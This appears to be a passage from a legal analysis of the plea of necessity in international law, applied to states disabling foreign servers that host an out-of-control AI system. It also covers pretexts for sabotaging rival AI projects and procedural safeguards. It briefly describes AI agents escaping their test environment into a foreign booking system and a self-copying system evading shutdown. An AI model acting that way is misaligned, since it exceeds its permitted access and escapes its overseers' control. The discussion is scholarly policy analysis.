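*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns of a high risk of abuse for this reason, and refers to Germany's use of necessity in both world wars. In August 1914, the German chancellor defended the invasion of neutral Belgium with the words "necessity knows no law". He said that France was ready to invade, a claim Belgium could not verify, and he did not accuse Belgium of wronging Germany. Article 25 would not excuse an invasion today, but a government could use the same kind of argument to justify a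 much smaller intrusion.

### What can the host state not check?

In the example of the 400 servers, the host would have to take much of the threatened state's case on trust. The AI system's presence is the easiest part to check, because the machines are on the host's territory. Officials can ask the data centre who rents them and monitor what they send. But a data centre that serves AI companies may hold the files of hundreds of trained models, and officials cannot tell from the files whether anybody is still in charge of the system. Stolen credentials would be a useful clue, although ordinary fraudsters use them too. If the threatened state has already wiped the servers, the host can check very little.

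Most of the evidence that the system is dangerous comes from the threatened state's own grid, and the threatened state decides which logs to show. Even honest investigators may not know the purpose of the code they find. Schaller observes that foreign code in a network may be there only to spy or as the first step in a devastating attack. A government that already wants to act can choose the second explanation.

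The host cannot easily check the deadline either, because the forecast of the blackout depends on data that only the grid operator has. The "last window of opportunity" approach makes this problem worse by letting a state act long before the harm is expected. Schaller thinks this makes the plea particularly prone to abuse, and doubts that the approach is customary law for necessity. The approach is especially convenient for a government acting against an AI system that can copy itself, since the government can always say that the system might move tomorrow.

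The claim that nothing milder would work is the hardest to check. The host would need to know how the threatened state defends its grid and what tools its cyber agency has, and governments keep both secret. An honest government can list what it tried and when each attempt failed, but the host could not confirm the claim from the list alone.

### What would a pretext look like?

Imagine two rival countries that both build advanced AI. One has a data centre with 60,000 chips, where a company is training the country's most capable model. The other country's government fears it is falling behind. Its cyber agency breaks into the data centre's control system and stops the cooling, and much of the hardware overheats and fails. When investigators trace the intrusion, the government admits it. It says an uncontrolled AI system inside the data centre had begun to attack its ports, and it had only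 hours to respond and no time to call the other government. It publishes 12 pages of logs from its own network.

The rival replies that the company was running an ordinary training job. Outsiders cannot easily decide who is right, because the damaged machines no longer show what they were doing and the logs come from the government whose plea depends on them. The rival also has a motive to lie, because admitting it had lost control of an AI system would be embarrassing.

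The plea should fail even if the logs are genuine. The agency could have cut connections instead of destroying hardware, so it is hard to argue that destruction was the only way. Destroying hardware on this scale probably also counts as force, which, on most readings, Article 25 doesn't excuse. But a tribunal would hear these arguments only after the rival's project had already stopped.

A half-true story would be more dangerous. Suppose the company's agents really had left their test environment and spent an afternoon inside a foreign port's booking system, much as an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The company noticed and shut them down. A month later, the foreign government cites the incident as proof that the whole project is out of control, and disables the data centre. The logs are real, and other countries remember similar cases. The claim that a grave peril still exists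 is false, but it is a matter of judgement, and the government can always find an expert who agrees.

Governments may have a serious motive for telling such a story. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state which saw a rival racing towards AI dominance might sabotage the rival's project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argued that a rival's project could be threatening because the rival might either lose control of its AI or keep control and gain power over everyone else.

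Loss of control over the system could support a plea of necessity, but only if it had created a grave and imminent peril. Fear that a rival will succeed could not, because it is fear of a future shift in power. Governments have had the same fear about each other's fleets, factories and missiles, and Article 25 does not excuse sabotaging them. A government that acted out of this fear would therefore have a strong incentive to claim that the system was out of control. If it acted secretly, it might say nothing until the sabotage was discovered and only then make that claim.

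In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that advanced AI would let one country dominate the others. But a rival might still take extreme preventive action if it believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such action is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They also cite research on how Chinese military writers viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, and a government that thinks this way would not be reassured to hear that a data centre is private.

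Some signs can help distinguish a pretext from a real emergency. A government that truly feared a runaway system would want to warn the host and every other country where copies might be running. It would also want to preserve evidence and disable only the affected machines. A saboteur has reasons to shut down the whole building, destroy the evidence and stay silent. None of these signs is conclusive, because frightened officials with little time may also overreact and explain too little.

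### Who bears the risk of an honest mistake?

Now suppose the threatened state is sincere. Its specialists trace the harmful commands to the 400 servers, and it disables them. The blackout happens anyway, because the AI system was running in another country and had only relayed its traffic through the host. Hospitals in the host state lose access to their records for three hours. Someone may even have arranged the mistake. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that attackers can use a false flag operation to disguise where an attack comes from. A hostile government could plant an AI system in a neighbour's data centre to provoke a third country into attacking the data centre.

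The test in Article 25 is objective, so the threatened state's sincerity does not excuse it. But "objective" could mean either that the peril and the lack of alternatives must have existed in fact, or that a reasonable state with the same evidence would have believed that both existed. The International Law Commission's tolerance of some uncertainty seems to support the second reading, as does the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which would let a state act when a reasonable state would. The Commission's warning that a state which misjudges the situation acts at its own risk supports the first.

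These statements are easier to reconcile if the Commission's tolerance applies only to the future. Nobody can know for certain whether a grid will fail in 20 hours, so a state may rely on a careful forecast. Whether the AI system is running on a particular server is a present fact, even if it is hard to discover. On this reading, the threatened state could still plead necessity if the attack unexpectedly stopped an hour before the blackout was due. It could not plead necessity if it disabled the wrong machines, and it would owe the host full reparation even if its specialists had been careful. No court has settled the point, and a tribunal could extend the tolerance to present facts.

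It makes sense to put this risk on the threatened state, which chose the target, had the evidence, and could sometimes have reduced the doubt by waiting another hour or asking the host to look. The host had no part in the decision. Excusing sincere mistakes would also help dishonest governments, because a host could then expose a pretext only by proving what foreign officials had believed.

A cautious government that would be held responsible for a mistake might hesitate until it is too late. That is a real risk when many lives are at stake, but the government would still be allowed to act. If it is 90% sure it is right, it can disable the servers, provided it is prepared to accept responsibility if it turns out to be wrong.

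### Have courts kept the plea under control?

In comments that the United Nations published in 1998, before the Commission finished its work, Britain objected to letting a state depart from its obligations because it had judged this necessary to protect an interest it deemed essential. Britain wrote that such a defence "would be open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations". It was willing to consider a narrow provision for environmental emergencies that immediately threatened a state's territory, but did not think this justified a general rule. France accepted a general rule but wanted the text to say that the invoking state must establish each condition.

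The final article partly addresses Britain's concern, because the state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions. The article omits France's wording on the burden of proof, but the Commission's commentary also places that burden on the state pleading necessity. A host can therefore ask for proof, but nobody can make the other government produce it before it acts.

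Sloane calls necessity "notoriously subject to abuse" but does not think this alone is a reason to reject it. He worries that Article 25 may give a state "two bites at the apple", because many rules already contain their own emergency exception, and a state that fails to meet its conditions can try again under the general plea. For example, a government whose self-defence claim failed because nobody had attacked it could plead necessity for the same operation. To prevent this, the Commission takes the view that Article 25 does not cover matters that other rules already regulate, such as force. This gives less protection when an operation falls just short of force.

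*“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (Lahmann, 2020) mainly argues that even honest pleas could do damage if governments made them often enough. An emergency rule suspends the ordinary law, so states should need it rarely and briefly. But investigators usually take a long time to identify the people behind a cyber operation, because digital evidence is easy to fake. States will therefore repeatedly face emergencies without a known culprit. If they plead necessity each time, the exception gradually becomes the normal practice, and no government can predict when others will respect its borders.

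Lahmann was writing about human hackers, but AI makes the point more pressing. Hardly any of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 came close to justifying a disabling operation. But if serious incidents became as regular as these minor ones, states would struggle to describe the plea as a response to exceptional events. Governments have also begun to plan for routine use. A Swiss law adopted in 2017, for instance, allows the country's intelligence service to enter foreign computers that attackers are using against Swiss critical infrastructure.

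Defenders of the plea can reply that its conditions are strict and that judges have enforced them. Lahmann's 2023 article reviews this record. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ was not convinced that building along the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests. In *M/V Saiga* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected Guinea's claim that extending its customs laws beyond its territorial sea was the only way to protect its tax revenue on fuel sold to fishing vessels.

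Investment tribunals have been at least as strict. The *Sempra* tribunal said it could hardly accept that Argentina had only one way to respond to its economic crisis, since countries have dealt with such crises in many different ways. In 2020, another tribunal dismissed Madagascar's argument that police inaction had been the "only way" to handle a situation, saying the idea was obviously baseless. Lahmann concludes that judges have deliberately made this condition almost impossible to satisfy because of the risk of abuse.

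The record covers only the pleas that someone managed to bring before judges, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The wall case reached it because the UN General Assembly asked for a non-binding advisory opinion. Argentina had to defend its plea so often because investment treaties allow foreign companies to sue. A host state whose servers have stopped working usually has no comparable right to sue, and if the operation was secret, it may think the machines simply failed.

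Courts also rule years after the act. Hungary suspended its work on the Danube in 1989, and the ICJ ruled in 1997. If a tribunal took eight years to reject a pretext for sabotaging an AI project, the project would be long out of date, and the saboteur might think the sabotage was worth the damages. The threatened state might also refuse to show the tribunal its best evidence because the evidence came from spies. The tribunal could count the refusal against that state, but would still not learn what had happened.

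The United States suggested a faster check in its 1998 comments, which said that the UN Security Council, when acting to maintain peace, may deny a state's plea of necessity. This could restrain a small country with few allies on the Council. But any of the five permanent members could veto such a decision, and most of them are among the states best able to disable foreign servers.

The critics' evidence is incomplete too. Schaller and Lahmann predict a wave of abuse, but no state appears to have publicly defended a real cyber operation by pleading necessity. Strict conditions may also restrain states in ways that no judgment records, as when a legal adviser tells a minister that the plea would fail, and nobody can count how often that happens.

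### Could the plea be too strict as well?

Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel make the opposite complaint in *Necessity 20 Years On*, calling Article 25 a "blunt instrument" that has not given states much of a "safety valve". Tribunals judge with hindsight, demand a standard of proof that a government facing an uncertain danger often cannot meet, and insist on a single possible solution where no single solution exists. States have responded partly by writing their own emergency exceptions into investment treaties.

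This complaint has some force in the AI case. An honest threatened state may have 20 hours to understand a system that its own developer could not explain in a week. It would then have to convince judges who have since learned that a different filter on the grid's network would have stopped the attack. Lahmann mentions the legal scholar Martins Paparinskis's prediction that states may come to require "reasonable means" instead of the only means, but doubts that this would be wise, given the harm the plea already does to the rule of law.

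The plea of necessity can be both hard to win and easy to abuse. A government will probably lose if it has to defend the plea in court, but if it never has to, it can decide for itself that it has met every condition. Relaxing the conditions would help honest governments in court, but it would also make it easier for dishonest ones to justify themselves in public. Better procedures are more promising, because an honest government can follow most of them with little difficulty, while a dishonest one would risk exposure.

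In the running example, the threatened state can wait up to 14 hours before giving the order. Any procedure that takes longer can only apply after the operation.

### Emergency plans with fixed steps

Lahmann's plan for moving from defensive to intrusive measures is the easiest restraint for a state to adopt on its own. His 2020 article describes a five-stage model of this kind developed by Germany's interior ministry. The first two stages are defensive and include firewalls, anti-virus software and diverting the attacker's data. In the third, officials gather evidence about who is responsible. In the fourth, they may enter the attacking system to delete stolen data. They may destroy servers only in the fifth stage, as a last resort.

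Such a plan would expose a government that went straight to the last stage. It would also make a false story harder to maintain, because the earlier stages leave evidence outside the cyber agency. If a government says it asked internet providers to block the servers and told grid engineers to switch to manual control, many people can confirm or deny it. In the overheated data centre case, a journalist could ring the ports and ask what they did that day.

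A government with a plan could still lie about why the earlier stages failed, or could have written those stages as formalities. Giving it the benefit of the doubt, as Lahmann would, seems safe only if others can be sure that the plan existed beforehand. To show this, the government could publish an outline or leave a sealed copy with a neutral institution, without revealing how it defends each substation.

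If the plan sets time limits, it causes little delay. The threatened state might allow two hours for blocking traffic and four for manual control, and work on both while it waits for the host's answer. Political approval could take longer. Under the Swiss law, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decides whether the intelligence service may carry out such an intrusion. Getting ministers together may take an hour or two, but it makes identifiable people responsible for the decision.

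To be ready for the plan's later stages, an agency usually needs to know about unrepaired flaws in other people's software. Lahmann points out that this gives the agency a reason to keep those flaws secret, and that criminals or rival states may find them in the meantime. A threatened state could thus leave its own grid open to attack in order to be able to defend it by acting abroad. Lahmann would require every state that keeps flaws secret for this purpose to have a legal process for deciding which ones to keep, with disclosure as the default.

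### Preserved evidence

The threatened state should keep its own logs from the grid, the analysis it used to identify the 400 servers, and a record of who decided what and when. It should also avoid destroying the evidence on the servers. Suspending the AI system's accounts is a mild measure that also leaves the disks in place, so the host's specialists can examine them the next morning. If they find no trace of the system, the threatened state will have to explain why it acted against those servers.

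Preserved evidence would therefore expose a completely invented danger and many exaggerated ones, but it is weaker against forgery. Before it acts, a state can calculate a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the host or a neutral institution. This would prove that nobody edited the logs afterwards, but not that they were genuine. Comparing them with records held by internet providers in other countries would be a better test of that.

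Calculating the fingerprint takes minutes, but copying the disks of 400 servers could take many hours, and their working memory is lost when the power goes off. A reasonable compromise would be to copy a few machines first and leave the rest untouched after the suspension. If the system is about to escape, even this may take too long, and the threatened state would later have to explain why it destroyed evidence that could have helped it.

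The host should normally keep any copies of the disks. A foreign agency that copied 400 disks would also take hospital records, and if some of the disks belonged to a rival's AI company, the agency might get the model it was hoping to steal. A state that sincerely wanted to prove its case could ask the host to seal the disks in the presence of a third party. Some states would not trust the host to do this, because the host may want to hide its own negligence.

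### Prompt public reports

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers necessity, contains no such duty. A threatened state could voluntarily publish an account within, say, three days, explaining what the danger was, which machines it disabled, what it had tried before, whom it had warned, and whether it still had access.

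The main benefit is that the government would have to commit to one version early. In the half-true pretext, it would have to say on the third day which attack was under way when it acted, rather than wait to see which explanation other states found most convincing. A firm rule would also make silence suspicious. If investigators later discovered an unreported intrusion, the state responsible could hardly say that it had believed in its plea all along.

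Reporting rules give outsiders an account to check. Companies that run large networks, rival governments and independent researchers may each hold a small part of the evidence, which they can compare with what a government reports. A government that plans carefully can still publish a false report, and reporting rules do nothing against sabotage that nobody discovers.

Reporting after the operation does not delay it, but a detailed report may reveal an intelligence source or the flaw that the agency used. It could also help other copies of the AI system, if any are still running and can read the news. The threatened state could deal with these risks by giving the host a full account at once and leaving technical details out of the public version for a few weeks. An unlimited exception for national security would make the duty to report worthless.

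### Outside technical verification

Review by independent specialists could test more of the threatened state's account than any other restraint. They could examine whether the AI system was on the servers, whether the servers were attacking the grid, and perhaps whether a milder measure would have worked. Lahmann takes his model from the 1969 Intervention Convention on oil pollution casualties, which states concluded after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. As he describes it, the treaty lets an endangered coastal state act first and leaves fault to be settled afterwards by conciliation or arbitration. He would apply the same approach to cyber operations, and a state would have to pay compensation if a neutral arbiter found that it had hit an uninvolved system or acted disproportionately.

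The arbiter could be a court, an arbitral tribunal, a commission set up for one incident or a permanent body of technical experts. Microsoft and the research organisation RAND have both proposed international bodies to establish who was behind major cyberattacks. Lahmann thinks such bodies would be more useful after an incident than during one, but he admits governments have been sceptical about creating them.

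A full investigation would not fit into 14 hours. Lahmann quotes the researchers Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who say that the quality of attribution depends on the time available, and the same is probably true of understanding an unfamiliar AI system. A small team on permanent call could still answer one narrow question within a few hours, such as whether these servers are sending commands to the grid. Its answer would not prove the danger was grave, but it would have exposed the invented attack on the ports. If even a few hours is too long, verification would have to come afterwards.

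Access is a bigger obstacle than speed. A country would be reluctant to let foreign experts into the data centre where its most advanced model is being trained, even if it had nothing to hide, and if it refused, it would look guilty. The experts would need rules that limited them to network traffic, account records and the machines in question, and kept them away from the model.

The teams that verify attacks would also have to be credibly neutral. Schaller mentions a 2015 recommendation by UN experts that states should not use their authorised emergency response teams for malicious activity. If a team verified an attack and then helped to disable the servers, no host state would admit it again.

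### Agreements that replace necessity with consent

States could also agree in advance on what they may do to each other's servers. Suppose two neighbours sign a treaty that allows either to suspend accounts in the other's data centres if the accounts are attacking critical infrastructure, nobody has come forward as the system's operator, and the host has failed to answer an emergency number for six hours. A threatened state that kept to these terms would have the host's consent and would not need to plead necessity.

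A treaty in which the host state consents to specific measures would prevent a good deal of abuse, because outsiders can check a clear permission much more easily than a claim about essential interests and perils. If the treaty allowed only suspension and the threatened state wiped the disks, that state would have exceeded the host's consent, whatever it said about the danger. The parties could also agree in advance who would verify the facts and how they would settle disputes.

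In a crisis, such an agreement would be the fastest of these restraints, since lawyers on both sides would already know the rules. Under the 1969 convention, a coastal state facing an emergency must inform and consult those whose interests are at stake before it acts, unless the case is extremely urgent. Lahmann would also give private operators a place in the procedure, so the company that runs the data centre would receive a warning along with the host's government, and could perhaps end the attack itself.

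Negotiating the agreement is the slow part. The *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in March 1967, and states did not adopt the convention until November 1969, even though the accident was public and involved no military secrets. Schaller therefore suggests starting with a political code of conduct on notification, consultation and contact points. The code would not count as consent, so a state that relied on it would still need the plea of necessity.

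In 1998, Britain asked the Commission to consider implied or retrospective consent for emergencies in which a state has to rescue people in another country from a fire or flood and has no time to ask. The idea is attractive for rescues, but for disabling operations it would bring back the original problem, because the threatened state would decide for itself what the host would have wanted. A written agreement avoids this if the official who signs it can bind the state, which Britain stressed that minor officials cannot do.

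Some operations are probably unsuitable for such an agreement. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state may not decide in advance to kill innocent people on board. Lahmann thinks cyber emergencies are closer to oil spills than to hijackings. That is true of suspending an account, but less obviously true of cutting power to a building on which intensive care wards depend, and a treaty should not permit that in advance.

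Lahmann also thinks it reasonable to object that clear rules might make operations against foreign servers more common. A moderate increase might be acceptable if the treaty permits only small, reversible steps and the host receives a full report each time. A more serious problem is that close neighbours are the most likely to sign, and they would probably have helped each other anyway. Rivals with advanced AI industries have the most to gain from clear limits, but they also trust each other the least.

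Schaller thinks states still have a reason to negotiate, because any of them could one day need the plea or have it invoked against them. Two AI powers could start with an agreement that covers only unclaimed systems on rented commercial servers and excludes the data centres where they train their own models. Each could then sign without opening its most sensitive buildings to the other. A government that disabled one of those data centres could not claim the other's consent and would have to prove necessity in full.
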